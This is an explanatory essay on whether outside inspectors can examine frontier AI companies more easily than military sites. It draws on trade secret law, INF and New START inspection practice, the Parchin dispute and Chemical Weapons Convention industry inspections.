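# Why inspecting AI companies may be easier than inspecting military sites

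## What the argument says and what it assumes

Some writers on AI governance argue that outsiders can inspect a frontier AI company more easily than a military site, chiefly because the company is guarding trade secrets rather than state secrets. Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and China's DeepSeek, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They make promises about safety, lawmakers write rules for them, and some researchers want treaties that would limit what they build. Anyone who relies on such a rule or promise needs verification, the process of finding out whether it is being kept. Inspection is the part of verification in which outsiders examine a site, its records, its equipment or its staff.

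Suppose one inspector asks to walk through a missile plant to check that it no longer makes a banned type of missile, and another asks an AI company for its training logs to check that no training run exceeded an agreed size. The logs record which computing jobs ran, on how many chips and for how long. The government that owns the plant fears exposing state secrets, which are protected by law because their disclosure could harm national security. The inspector might learn the design and number of missiles that the treaty does not cover, or where to aim in a war. The AI company fears that a competitor will learn how it trains its models and catch up. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, makes the same distinction between states, which worry that other states will exploit weaknesses in their military and industrial systems, and companies, which worry about losing the insights behind their competitive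 advantage. A company whose secrets leak loses money, which a court can compensate with damages, but an army may lose a war, which no court can compensate.

### The four premises

Spelled out, the argument needs four premises. They are a reconstruction from several writers, none of whom sets them out together.

1. Contracts, redaction and compensation can limit the harm from a leaked trade secret.
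2. Companies already keep detailed records and already accept auditors.
3. Fines, liability, investors, customers and staff can move a company.
4. A government can compel a company on its territory, while nobody can compel a sovereign army.

The premise about leaks depends mostly on redaction, which works when inspectors can get their answer without learning the secret. Someone checking the size of a training run, for example, needs the number of chips and the hours but not the recipe. The chemical industry is the natural test, because its plants admit inspectors under managed access, meaning agreed limits such as covered equipment or restricted rooms. The failed inspection protocol for biological weapons is harder to square with the premise. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) lists the exposure of civilian biotechnology, possibly including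 its trade secrets, among the main reasons the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification. Trade secrets, then, can apparently stop an inspection system too.

The AI industry's records look promising for inspectors. According to *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026), most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and constantly save logs of experiments and computing jobs. An inspector would need little more than permission to read them. But a company writes these logs for its own use and controls what goes into them, so they are weaker evidence for a suspicious outsider than for a manager. Nuclear inspectors at uranium enrichment plants face the same difficulty with an operator's accounts. Harack notes that developers generally give outside evaluators only "black box" access,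 which lets them put questions to a model and read the answers but not examine the training data, the algorithms or the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The outside evaluators at Anthropic and elsewhere can show how much more access a company will give, especially the embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access close to an employee's.

AI companies can come under pressure from customers, shareholders and employees. An army has no customers or shareholders, and soldiers who petition against their orders risk a court martial. Choussat and Khoja report that on July 28, 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the message. But endorsing a message is much easier than letting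 inspectors into a server room, and investors who have paid for a technical lead may prefer that nobody look at it. Disclosure and access laws in Europe and the United States are a test of whether fines and liability can also put pressure on companies.

The premise about compulsion is strongest when a government is inspecting companies in its own country. It controls their licences and market access, and it can control their supply of chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes that only developers who submit to oversight be allowed to accumulate the chips needed for the largest training runs. The other half of the premise, that nobody can compel an army, has an exception for countries that have just won a war. The Allies imposed inspections on Germany after the First World War, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) finds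 that both the British and the French thought the inspections worked.

A bigger limit is that a government can't compel foreign companies to accept inspection. Washington can compel OpenAI but not DeepSeek. If the American and Chinese governments want to check each other's companies, each needs the other's consent, as it would to inspect a missile factory or military base under an arms control treaty, and much of the advantage claimed for companies over such sites disappears. The proposal for mutual American and Chinese inspection therefore tests the argument, as do hidden computing and classified projects, which a government may itself be hiding.

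### What trade secret law protects

A trade secret is business information that has value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Almost anything can qualify, but specific details qualify more easily than general descriptions. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, gives the example of a company with a novel rule for filtering its training data. The company can say that it filters the data without revealing the rule.

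A company can normally show a trade secret to an outsider without losing legal protection for it, as long as the outsider owes the company a duty of confidence, usually under a contract. For example, code is still a trade secret after an auditor reads it under a confidentiality agreement, but not after the company shows it to a visitor who has promised nothing. Inspection of companies depends heavily on this rule.

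Governments differ from other visitors because they can change the rules. The leading American case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1984. Monsanto, a chemical company, had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency to sell pesticides. Federal law let the agency publish much of this data and use it to judge competitors' applications. Monsanto argued that this took its property without the compensation that the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires.

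The Court agreed that a trade secret can be property under that amendment. Whether the government had *taken* the property depended on what the law had led Monsanto to expect when it handed over the data.

| Date of submission | What the law offered at the time | Would disclosure or reuse be a taking? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before October 22, 1972 | No promise of confidentiality for health and safety data | No |
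| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | An explicit guarantee for data that qualified as trade secrets | Yes, if it broke the guarantee and Monsanto did not get adequate compensation |
| From October 1, 1978 | Limited periods of exclusive use and compensation, with public disclosure of much safety data | No, within the terms of the law |

Monsanto also lost on the remedy. A lower court had barred the agency from applying the law, but the Supreme Court held that this was a mistake because the company could sue for money afterwards. This means that an owner in this position can be compensated for losing a secret but cannot keep it.

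For AI companies, the ruling supports the idea that a government may make disclosure a condition of doing business, so long as it announces the terms in advance and they serve a legitimate public purpose. It also means that a company's protection depends on the exact promise in the inspection law, and a legislature can write a weak one. A separate statute makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal trade secrets without authorisation, but the Court refused to read that as a guarantee to the companies. The pesticide law also barred the agency from passing data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies unless the original submitter agreed. An AI inspection scheme with inspectors from a rival country would give foreigners the kind of access that the pesticide law restricted, and the Fifth Amendment offers no claim against a foreign government whose inspector takes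 a secret home.

A live case applies these ideas to AI. In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's claim that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public." Hattingh doubts that a high-level summary gives away anything of the sort, and reads the law as a condition of selling in California, though a weaker one for models already released, since their makers can no longer opt out. In March 2026 a federal court found xAI unlikely to win its takings claim as pleaded. The legal guide Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* records that the judge accepted that datasets could, hypothetically, be trade secrets but found xAI's description of its own too abstract. The appeals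 court heard the case on November 18, 2026, and had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

Compensation is harder to get when a person leaks the information and a competitor benefits. xAI accused OpenAI of inducing a former xAI engineer to steal trade secrets, but a San Francisco judge dismissed the suit in June 2026 because xAI had failed to show any such inducement, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). A company that suspected a foreign inspector would find compensation even harder to get, since xAI's dispute was with another American company in an American court.

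### How much an inspection can safely reveal

Every inspection has to reveal enough to reassure the party that asked for it, and not so much that it endangers the party that opens its doors. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off and blame it for the rarity of arms control. Their model has two states. One may secretly build weapons, and the other watches. Write τ for the chance that the watcher detects an attempt in a given period. Somewhat simplified, the first state has no reason to cheat as long as

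δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that one period's attempt succeeds, k is its cost, and G is what the new weapons would gain the cheater compared with being caught and punished. S is the value the deal saves by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the reward the cheater stands to lose, weighted by the chance that the watcher finds out (a successful attempt reveals itself). The right side is the expected profit from trying. Better monitoring raises the left side, so a deal cannot hold if τ is below some minimum level.

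There is also a maximum amount of monitoring that a deal can include. Monitoring also reveals other things, such as how a base is laid out or how thin its defences are, and past some point the inspecting side would gain more by exploiting this information than by keeping the deal. The state under inspection can foresee this, so it refuses. Britain did so between the world wars, when the Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had run down. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

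Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring reveals nothing that would help the watcher in a conflict, a deal always exists, however tempting it is to cheat. There is then no maximum on the monitoring the inspected side can accept, so it can open up until cheating is sure to be detected. This result matters a great deal for AI. They expect the trade-off to be mild where civilian firms with no security role own the sites, and severe where the military does, because military sites hold other secrets. This is how they explain the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of the military bases where weapons-related explosives testing had reportedly taken place.

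This is the best theoretical support the argument has, but it holds only while an AI company's secrets stay commercial. If advanced AI decides the balance of military power, a training method that leaks to a rival state shifts that balance much as a leaked missile design would, even if the law still classes it as a commercial secret. The risk of inspection therefore depends largely on who the inspector works for. A domestic regulator can read the training logs without helping a foreign army, provided it keeps them secret, but an inspector from a rival government could pass what it learns to its own military. Using a neutral body would help if both sides trusted it, but Coe and Vaynman note that the CIA penetrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq during the 1990s.

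Harack and colleagues adopt the trade-off and name three things that make it better or worse: how sensitive the information is, how much the inspection reveals beyond what it needs to, and how much the other side's spies already know. In footnotes, they reason that a method that satisfies armies and intelligence agencies can probably protect commercial information in most cases, and that the location of computing hardware may matter a lot to a military and much less to a business. Choussat and Khoja build on the point about what spies already know, arguing that states can steal AI companies' secrets so easily that letting inspectors in would change little. There is some support for this, since in 2024 Belfield reported that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal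 insiders. But this argument differs from the premise that the law can limit the harm of a leak. It depends on the secrets being already lost, and a company that is spending heavily on security has no reason to concede that.

### Who has made the argument

The idea of inspecting AI companies on a nuclear model became widely discussed in 2023. That May, OpenAI's leaders called for an international authority that could inspect the most powerful AI projects and require audits of them. They compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. The same year, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international body that would certify countries for their oversight of AI, and limited the plan to civilian AI. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a sceptical article, examined how technology with both civilian and military uses affects the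 prospects for arms control. Harack and colleagues cite it among works that found the verification of AI politically infeasible, but object that these works did not consider ways to check private data without exposing them.

Belfield argued in 2024 that an inspection regime could concentrate on the world's five to ten biggest companies, because frontier AI needs huge, visible and expensive data centres. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Under his plan, companies would first report to their own governments, audits of data centres would follow, and an international agency would monitor compliance. He concedes that the case weakens if companies learn to spread training over many sites. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that they will, and conclude that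 states cannot yet verify rules about computing in data centres but could after a few years of serious work.

These writers do not say that inspecting AI companies is easy. Harack, writing alone in April 2026, says that AI verification generally looks like arms control, and he prefers computer code to human inspectors because people can check what the code will reveal. He thinks existing hardware for confidential computing, which runs a check on private data and shows only the result, is probably good enough for commercial models. But he would not trust it with state secrets "or the formula for Coca-Cola", which suggests that some trade secrets need as much protection as military ones.

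Choussat and Khoja made the boldest version of the argument in August 2026. They want the United States and China to place inspectors inside each other's AI companies, and say the plan needs no new technology. If inspectors could count nuclear warheads in each other's countries, they write, "they can certainly check worklogs in Silicon Valley and Shenzhen." Here they take for granted that a company is easier to inspect than a military site. The four premises are an attempt to supply reasons for that assumption. Choussat and Khoja provide most of the material on records and staff, Belfield provides much of the material on compulsion, and the legal basis for compensation comes from a pesticide case that predates all of these companies.

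Objections to the argument concern confidentiality, access and coverage. Confidentiality is at risk because inspectors remember what they see, and one of them may work for a rival. A company can limit access by turning inspectors away or admitting them only to the rooms and files it has chosen. Coverage is the share of the relevant work, sites and actors that an inspection system can reach. Harack and colleagues point out that it is hard to prove, because even a state that can document what a known team has been doing can hardly show that no other team exists.

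The same five questions apply to a missile base, a chemical plant and an AI company: what was secret, who could refuse entry, what the inspectors saw, what they could not see, and what happened in the end. A case where firms kept their secrets but could send inspectors away would support the premise about leaks but not the one about compulsion. An inspection could also fail even if all four premises were true, because inspectors could see everything on the list while the forbidden work went on somewhere else.

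## Missile factories and military bases under arms control treaties

In December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range. They began admitting each other's inspectors to missile sites in 1988, while each still had thousands of warheads aimed at the other. To check that production had stopped, each side posted inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile factories.

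### Two factory gates

American inspectors went to Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres northeast of Moscow, whose factory had assembled the banned SS-20 missile. It was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two were easy to confuse because their first stages looked alike and they left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website, the main difference was in the stages. The SS-20 had two and the SS-25 had three, and the second stage was 2.87 metres long in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres long in the SS-25. Much of the inspectors' work was checking for this 20-centimetre difference.

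Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the plant, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could patrol the perimeter but not go inside. Under the treaty's inspection protocol, which FAS reproduces, they could weigh and measure every vehicle that came out. Vehicles too small or too light to hold a banned missile could leave without further inspection. If the Soviets declared that a railcar held a large missile, the Americans could measure the canister and take an image of its contents. Eight times a year, they could also pick a canister at random and look inside without removing the missile. The factory's managers could therefore never be sure of getting a hidden SS-20 past the inspectors.

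The assembly line stayed secret, but the inspectors had to report each month how many vehicles carrying large missiles or missile stages had left the plant, so Washington knew roughly how fast the Soviet Union was building SS-25s.

The Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where a private company, the Hercules Corporation, had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. The United States opened this plant largely for reciprocity. The plant was still operating, and 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week. According to FAS, before the inspectors arrived, workers put up a two-mile fence and all employees received training on the treaty and security. The Soviets used a tape measure and a measuring rod to check whether any cargo was longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres, the size of the Pershing II's first stage.

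The case of Hercules, a defence contractor, is relevant to the premise that a government can compel a company on its own territory. The US government agreed to let a rival's inspectors watch the company's private factory, and Hercules arranged its work around them. According to the history, the American general in charge of the inspections praised the company's cooperation "after a difficult start".

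The worst dispute at either site concerned CargoScan, an X-ray machine large enough to scan a railcar. The treaty let the Americans use one at Votkinsk, but Soviet officials first had to approve its technical documents and operating procedures. American experts declared the machine ready in January 1990. In late February the Soviets raised concerns about how the Americans would store data on magnetic tape, how the two sides would run the machine together and whether the X-rays were safe.

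On March 1 a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and the Soviets would not let the Americans scan it. According to FAS, the railcar sat in a building in the American compound, under constant watch, until the evening of March 9, when plant officials said they were taking it away. The American commander protested and asked them to open the canister, which they did. Two more railcars left that day after being inspected by hand but not scanned. US Secretary of State James Baker complained to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both countries spent five days at the plant working out new procedures. The scanner was in use by the end of March. Lifflander (2015), in The Moscow Times, calls the episode a rare low point in the treaty's history.

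The treaty gave the Americans the right to take images, but the Soviets' right to approve the equipment helped keep the X-ray machine out of use for almost 21 months after the first inspectors arrived. An AI company could delay inspections in the same way if inspectors needed its approval before running software on its servers.

INF monitoring ended on May 31, 2001, after 13 years. American monitors stayed at Votkinsk under a later treaty, but without the X-ray machine, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency's fact sheet *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*. Russia no longer had monitors at any American plant, because the United States had stopped producing the missile that would have entitled Russia to them. The American monitors eventually left too. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010),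 the United States tried to restore the monitoring in a new treaty, but Russia refused and agreed only to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant, so that American satellites could watch for it.

### Counting warheads under New START

That new treaty, New START, took effect in February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. Its inspectors went further than those at Votkinsk, because they entered operational nuclear bases and counted the warheads on a missile. The US government explained the procedure to the Senate in its *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. An inspection of a missile base went like this:

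1. Twice a year, each side gave the other data on its missiles, launchers, bombers and warheads and where they were. Every missile and bomber had its own identifying number.
2. The inspecting side gave at least 32 hours' notice that a team of up to ten people was coming, without saying which base it would visit.
3. Within four hours of landing, the team leader normally named the base.
4. Within another hour, the host had to freeze it. No missile could leave, nor could any closed container big enough to hold one, and nobody could start adding or removing warheads.
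5. The host had 24 hours to bring the team to the base. There it handed over a written list of how many warheads each deployed missile carried, and the team chose one missile.
6. The host prepared the front of the missile for viewing, out of the inspectors' sight if it wished, and could put covers over the warheads. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to count them, from no more than five metres away.

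The covers, a form of managed access, hid the design of the warheads but could not obscure how many there were. If the host said that an object beside the warheads was not nuclear, it had to convince the inspectors, and it could use a neutron detector to do so. Inspectors could not take their own photographs and could speak to the base's staff only through an escort.

Inspectors checked only one missile per visit, but the host had to declare the warhead numbers before it knew which missile they would choose, so any false number risked being caught. If one missile in ten carried an extra warhead, ten random picks from the whole force would find at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

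New START allowed each side ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons and eight more to places such as storage sites and repair facilities. Both sides used all 18 visits in 2011, according to the US State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* points out that the treaty did not track warheads once they came off their launchers, and that it counted each bomber as one warhead although a bomber could carry 16 to 20. An earlier treaty had named a few suspect sites for inspection, but New START had no such list and relied on satellites to detect anything at undeclared sites.

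The two countries carried out 328 inspections before pausing them by agreement in March 2020 because of the pandemic. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) explains why they never resumed. In August 2022 the United States gave notice of an inspection, and Russia responded by "temporarily" exempting all its facilities. The treaty did allow temporary exemptions, but the negotiators had intended them for cases such as an air base supporting a military operation or a site hit by a natural disaster. The United States objected that Russia had not named a problem at any particular site. Russia answered that American visa and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors at home, making the inspections one-sided. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine.

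New START expired on February 5, 2026, after fifteen years, and inspectors had worked for only about nine of them. Russia had offered to keep to the main limits for another year, but the United States did not respond. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, reports that the Kremlin said in late September that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday". At that point, no nuclear arms control treaty between the two countries was in force. Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says that Putin, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks. This falls far short of an agreement on inspections.

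### The refusal at Parchin

For more than three years, Iran kept international inspectors away from part of Parchin, a large military complex southeast of Tehran where it develops and makes conventional explosives and munitions. The IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, had visited some of the complex's buildings twice in 2005 and found nothing suspicious. In November 2011 the agency reported information that Iran had installed a large steel chamber suited to explosives tests for a nuclear weapon in a different building. Early in 2012 the agency asked to see that building.

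Iran refused. It said that Parchin was a conventional military site, and it wanted to agree on general terms for the whole investigation first. Satellite images then showed Iran demolishing structures, removing soil and altering the building itself.

The IAEA gained access to Parchin in September 2015, under a confidential arrangement that accompanied the nuclear agreement of that July. Iranian staff took the samples while the agency monitored them, and the agency's director general briefly entered the building and found it empty. That December, the IAEA concluded in its final assessment that the evidence did not support Iran's account of the building as a chemical store, and that Iran's work at the site since February 2012 had "seriously undermined" the agency's ability to verify anything there. Its board closed the investigation the same month. In July 2025, after Israel and the United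 States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency, and inspectors lost access to far more than Parchin.

Russia has also refused an inspection, and with less trouble. The United States accused it of building a cruise missile, the 9M729, with a range that the INF Treaty banned. In December 2018, Russia said it would not let the Americans examine the missile, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile* (2018). The treaty's inspections had ended 17 years earlier, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

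### Why armies opened their gates

The Soviet Union and the United States each admitted the other's inspectors in return for sending its own. This exchange shaped daily life at Votkinsk and Magna, and Soviet officials kept asking how the Americans were treating their colleagues in Utah. FAS's *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections* notes that whatever happened at one site affected the other. Reciprocity can also give a country an excuse to refuse inspections, as it did for Russia in 2022. Iran had no inspectors at other countries' military sites, so it had no such exchange to protect.

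Inspections under the American and Russian treaties were easier partly because inspectors were looking for large objects and asking narrow questions about them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that these on-site inspections mostly involved simple measurement, and that the strongest of the treaties' verification systems had no known major failures. Measuring or counting weapons can settle a dispute without revealing how they work. At Parchin, by contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency wanted to know what had happened in a building years earlier, and Iran could remove much of the evidence while the two sides argued about access.

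Above all, both governments wanted the treaties. When the Soviets blocked the X-ray machine, the two sides settled the matter in less than a month because neither wanted to lose the agreement over it. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, comes to a similar view: whether countries can resolve such disputes depends mainly on their commitment to arms control, and less on technique. When that commitment is weaker, even a small disagreement can prevent a deal. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. They had other differences too, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

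Inspectors can get into military sites, but their access is hard to negotiate, limited to narrow questions and easy to withdraw. Some of this would apply to AI companies as well. If the United States and China agreed to inspect each other's companies, either government could stop admitting inspectors, as Russia did in 2022, even if the companies were willing to let them in.

AI inspectors would also often face harder questions. Checking how many chips a company has, and how long they ran, is a little like counting warheads under covers. Baker thinks states could make verifying large training runs no harder than problems nuclear arms control has managed, provided someone first develops ways to check chips without exposing the data on them. Judging what a computation was for is harder. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari observe in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that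 the same cluster of chips can train medical models and cyberweapons, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, whereas arms inspectors could often just check whether an object was present. To do this, AI inspectors would probably need to see the training data, the code or the model itself, which are what a company most wants to hide. Even checking the size of a training run could reveal more than a missile count does. Daley warns that the necessary data on chips and network traffic might show a rival how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which data centres do national security work.

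## Chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The best precedent for inspecting AI companies is the chemical industry, whose plants have been open to international inspectors since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. The convention, which has 193 member states, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks that members comply. Inspectors need to visit ordinary factories as well as military sites, because the factories handle many of the chemicals used to make weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent for inks, but it can be turned into mustard gas in one chemical step.

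At the end of 2024, 5,072 plants in 80 countries were subject to inspection, and inspectors visited 200 of them that year (OPCW, 2025). They also carried out their 500th industry inspection in China, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. American and Chinese companies already admit inspectors who may come from rival countries.

### What the industry gained by helping

While diplomats negotiated the Convention in Geneva during the 1980s and early 1990s, chemical companies worried that inspectors would spy on them. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) treats confidentiality as an acute problem in the talks. FindLaw's legal guide *The Chemical Weapons Convention* puts the loss of trade secrets first among American companies' concerns, ahead of legal liability, effects on trade and cost.

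The main trade associations nevertheless chose to help write the inspection rules. They advised the negotiators, some companies let governments rehearse inspections at their plants, and in 1989 officials and industry representatives from dozens of countries met in Canberra to discuss the treaty. In return, companies got strict confidentiality rules and, at most plants, short inspections. They also did not want the public to associate them with poison gas, and they had a commercial reason to want the treaty. It restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, so a company whose government stayed out could lose foreign customers. American manufacturers made this argument in 1997 when urging the Senate to ratify it.

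In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, called the trade-off between verification and protecting trade secrets unavoidable, but concluded that companies could reduce the risk by preparing for inspections.

Today, AI companies would lose nothing comparable by staying outside an inspection system. Governments would have to create a penalty, for instance by reserving large supplies of chips for companies that accept oversight, as Belfield proposes.

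### From declaration to final report

The Convention sorts plants by the chemicals they handle. Schedule 1 lists chemicals with little or no use except as weapons, Schedule 2 lists those with limited commercial uses, and Schedule 3 lists those that have been used as weapons or to make them, but that industry also uses in bulk. By far the largest group of plants makes organic chemicals that are not on the schedules, using equipment that could also make toxic ones. In the table, the numbers of plants come from the OPCW, and the notice periods and time limits come from the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for British firms.

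| Type of plant | Liable to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 (39%) | 24 hours | No limit |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 (18%) | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 (3%) | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 (3%) | 120 hours | 24 hours |

These inspections are routine and imply no accusation. Suppose a British ink manufacturer uses 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year. That is above the 10-tonne threshold for this Schedule 2 chemical, so the plant can be inspected. The company reports its figures to the British government, which must pass them to the OPCW within 90 days of the end of the year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. The government also sends a forecast for the coming year. The OPCW then uses an algorithm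 to choose which plants to inspect, based on the risk each one poses and when it was last inspected. British Schedule 2 plants have had an inspection every three to four years on average.

When the OPCW picks the ink plant, a British official calls the company immediately. Two to four inspectors fly in, and officials at the airport check their passports and compare their equipment with an approved list. Two civil servants and a technical adviser from Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory, stay with them for the whole visit. Other countries also use escorts. In Singapore, they act as intermediaries between the inspectors and the plant's staff, according to Singapore Customs.

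The visit begins with a briefing of up to three hours. The inspectors need it because the company's declaration does not describe its manufacturing processes. They also get a room they can lock and seal, so nobody at the plant can tamper with their equipment or notes.

The plant may also have a facility agreement, which settles in advance what inspectors can do there. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex, requires such an agreement to specify which areas inspectors may enter, which records they may see, how they will take samples and where confidential papers will stay.

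After the briefing, the inspectors usually tour the site and agree on a plan with their hosts. They look at the production line, its control room, disused buildings, waste treatment and even the first-aid room, where an unusual stock of antidotes might be a clue. They may watch staff operate the equipment but do not touch it themselves.

The inspectors then go through the accounts. For a Schedule 2 plant they check the past three years and the current year to date, using a calculation called a mass balance:

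opening stock + purchases + production = use + sales + waste and losses + closing stock

If the ink plant bought 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol and its records account for only 12, the company has to explain the other three. Inspectors compare sales invoices, delivery notes and production records, so to hide a diversion, a company would have to falsify several sets of documents consistently.

Inspectors can also ask for chemical samples, though they did so in only six of the 200 inspections in 2024. Plant staff take the sample while the inspectors watch, and the analysis happens on site if possible.

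### Keeping secrets during the visit

The company can protect its secrets through managed access. Staff can put a sheet over a machine that has nothing to do with the inspection, much as warheads are covered under New START. They can also log off computers, clear papers from desks, black out parts of documents or let only one inspector into a sensitive room. Under another technique, random selective access, the inspectors might choose one filing cabinet out of many, so the company can't prepare only the cabinet it would like them to open. The company can then remove unrelated secrets from the documents in the chosen cabinet.

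The British guide advises companies to use these methods sparingly, because routine use makes inspectors suspicious and leads to more questions. A company that hides something must still show in some other way that it is complying. If the inspectors can't get enough access or records to reach a conclusion, they can record an "uncertainty", which other governments would treat as a sign that the country may be breaking the treaty. In Britain, the company could also face prosecution.

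The Confidentiality Annex governs how inspectors collect and handle information. They may request only what they need, and they may not record anything they happen to see that is irrelevant to the treaty. The plant can keep sensitive plans and photographs locked up on its own premises. Inspectors may not disclose confidential information, even after they leave the job, and they sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the following five years.

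Within 24 hours of finishing, the inspectors produce a preliminary report. The company reviews the draft, can ask for changes to protect sensitive information, and must agree to the report's secrecy grade. The OPCW's *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008) lists potential damage to a commercial firm as one factor in choosing the grade. British officials check that departing inspectors have erased their computers' hard drives and are not taking any documents without the plant's consent. The OPCW usually issues the final report about two weeks later.

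Most of the problems inspectors find are paperwork mistakes. In 2024 they recommended that companies provide further information after 108 of the 200 inspections, and raised more serious issues after 11. They recorded no uncertainties. Errors in declarations had made three plants appear liable to inspection when they were not.

No chemical company seems to have shown publicly that an OPCW inspector took its trade secrets. This is encouraging for AI companies, but a company that lost a secret would have good reason to keep quiet and might never discover how a competitor learned it. The OPCW does report other security problems: governments made 10 errors in handling confidential information in 2024, down from 25 the year before, hackers repeatedly targeted the OPCW's staff, and an intruder got into its headquarters in December 2021. An organisation that collects secrets from many companies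 is an attractive target for spies, even if every inspector is honest.

If an inspector leaks a secret, the OPCW's director-general must investigate and can discipline the inspector or, in serious cases, lift their legal immunity. But the Confidentiality Annex exempts the organisation from liability, so a company that wants compensation has to rely on the law of its own country.

### What American law adds

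Under the US Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, the owner of a plant can refuse consent to an inspection for any reason or none, but the government can then ask a judge for a warrant. For a routine inspection, the government needs to show that the plant is liable to inspection and that the OPCW chose it under the agreed procedures, but it does not need evidence of wrongdoing. Wilfully blocking an authorised inspection is illegal under the U.S. Code. A company can therefore delay inspectors but probably can't keep them out for long, which supports the premise that governments can compel companies on their own territory.

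An FBI agent accompanies every inspection team, but the act bars staff of the environmental and workplace safety agencies from joining. The ban presumably reassures companies that a weapons inspection will not lead to a pollution case. The act also bars inspectors from seeing several kinds of information, including prices, personnel files and research data, unless the Convention requires it. An AI company would no doubt want the same exemptions, but inspectors may need to see its research records.

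A company that loses a secret to an inspector can sue the US government for compensation. The company must first present enough evidence that an inspector disclosed or took the information without permission, and the government must then disprove the claim. The government can try to recover what it pays. If the inspector was acting for a foreign country that refuses to pay, the attorney general can sue that country in an American court. The act prescribes sanctions of at least ten years against the inspector and any foreign company that knowingly helped with the leak.

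This goes well beyond ordinary trade secret law, and it gives some support to the idea that compensation can limit the harm from a leak. But a company still has to trace the leak to an inspector, and it must give a year's notice before it files its main claim. An AI company could lose much of its lead in that time.

Two other provisions protect the state as well as the company. One forbids sending samples from American inspections to laboratories abroad. At the end of 2024 the OPCW had approved 30 laboratories in 25 countries to test environmental samples, but only two were American, and the US government owns both. The rule may reassure a company worried about revealing its recipe, but it also stops foreign chemists from studying a military material made at a contractor's plant. It also gives other governments a reason to doubt the result, because the inspected country controls the laboratory.

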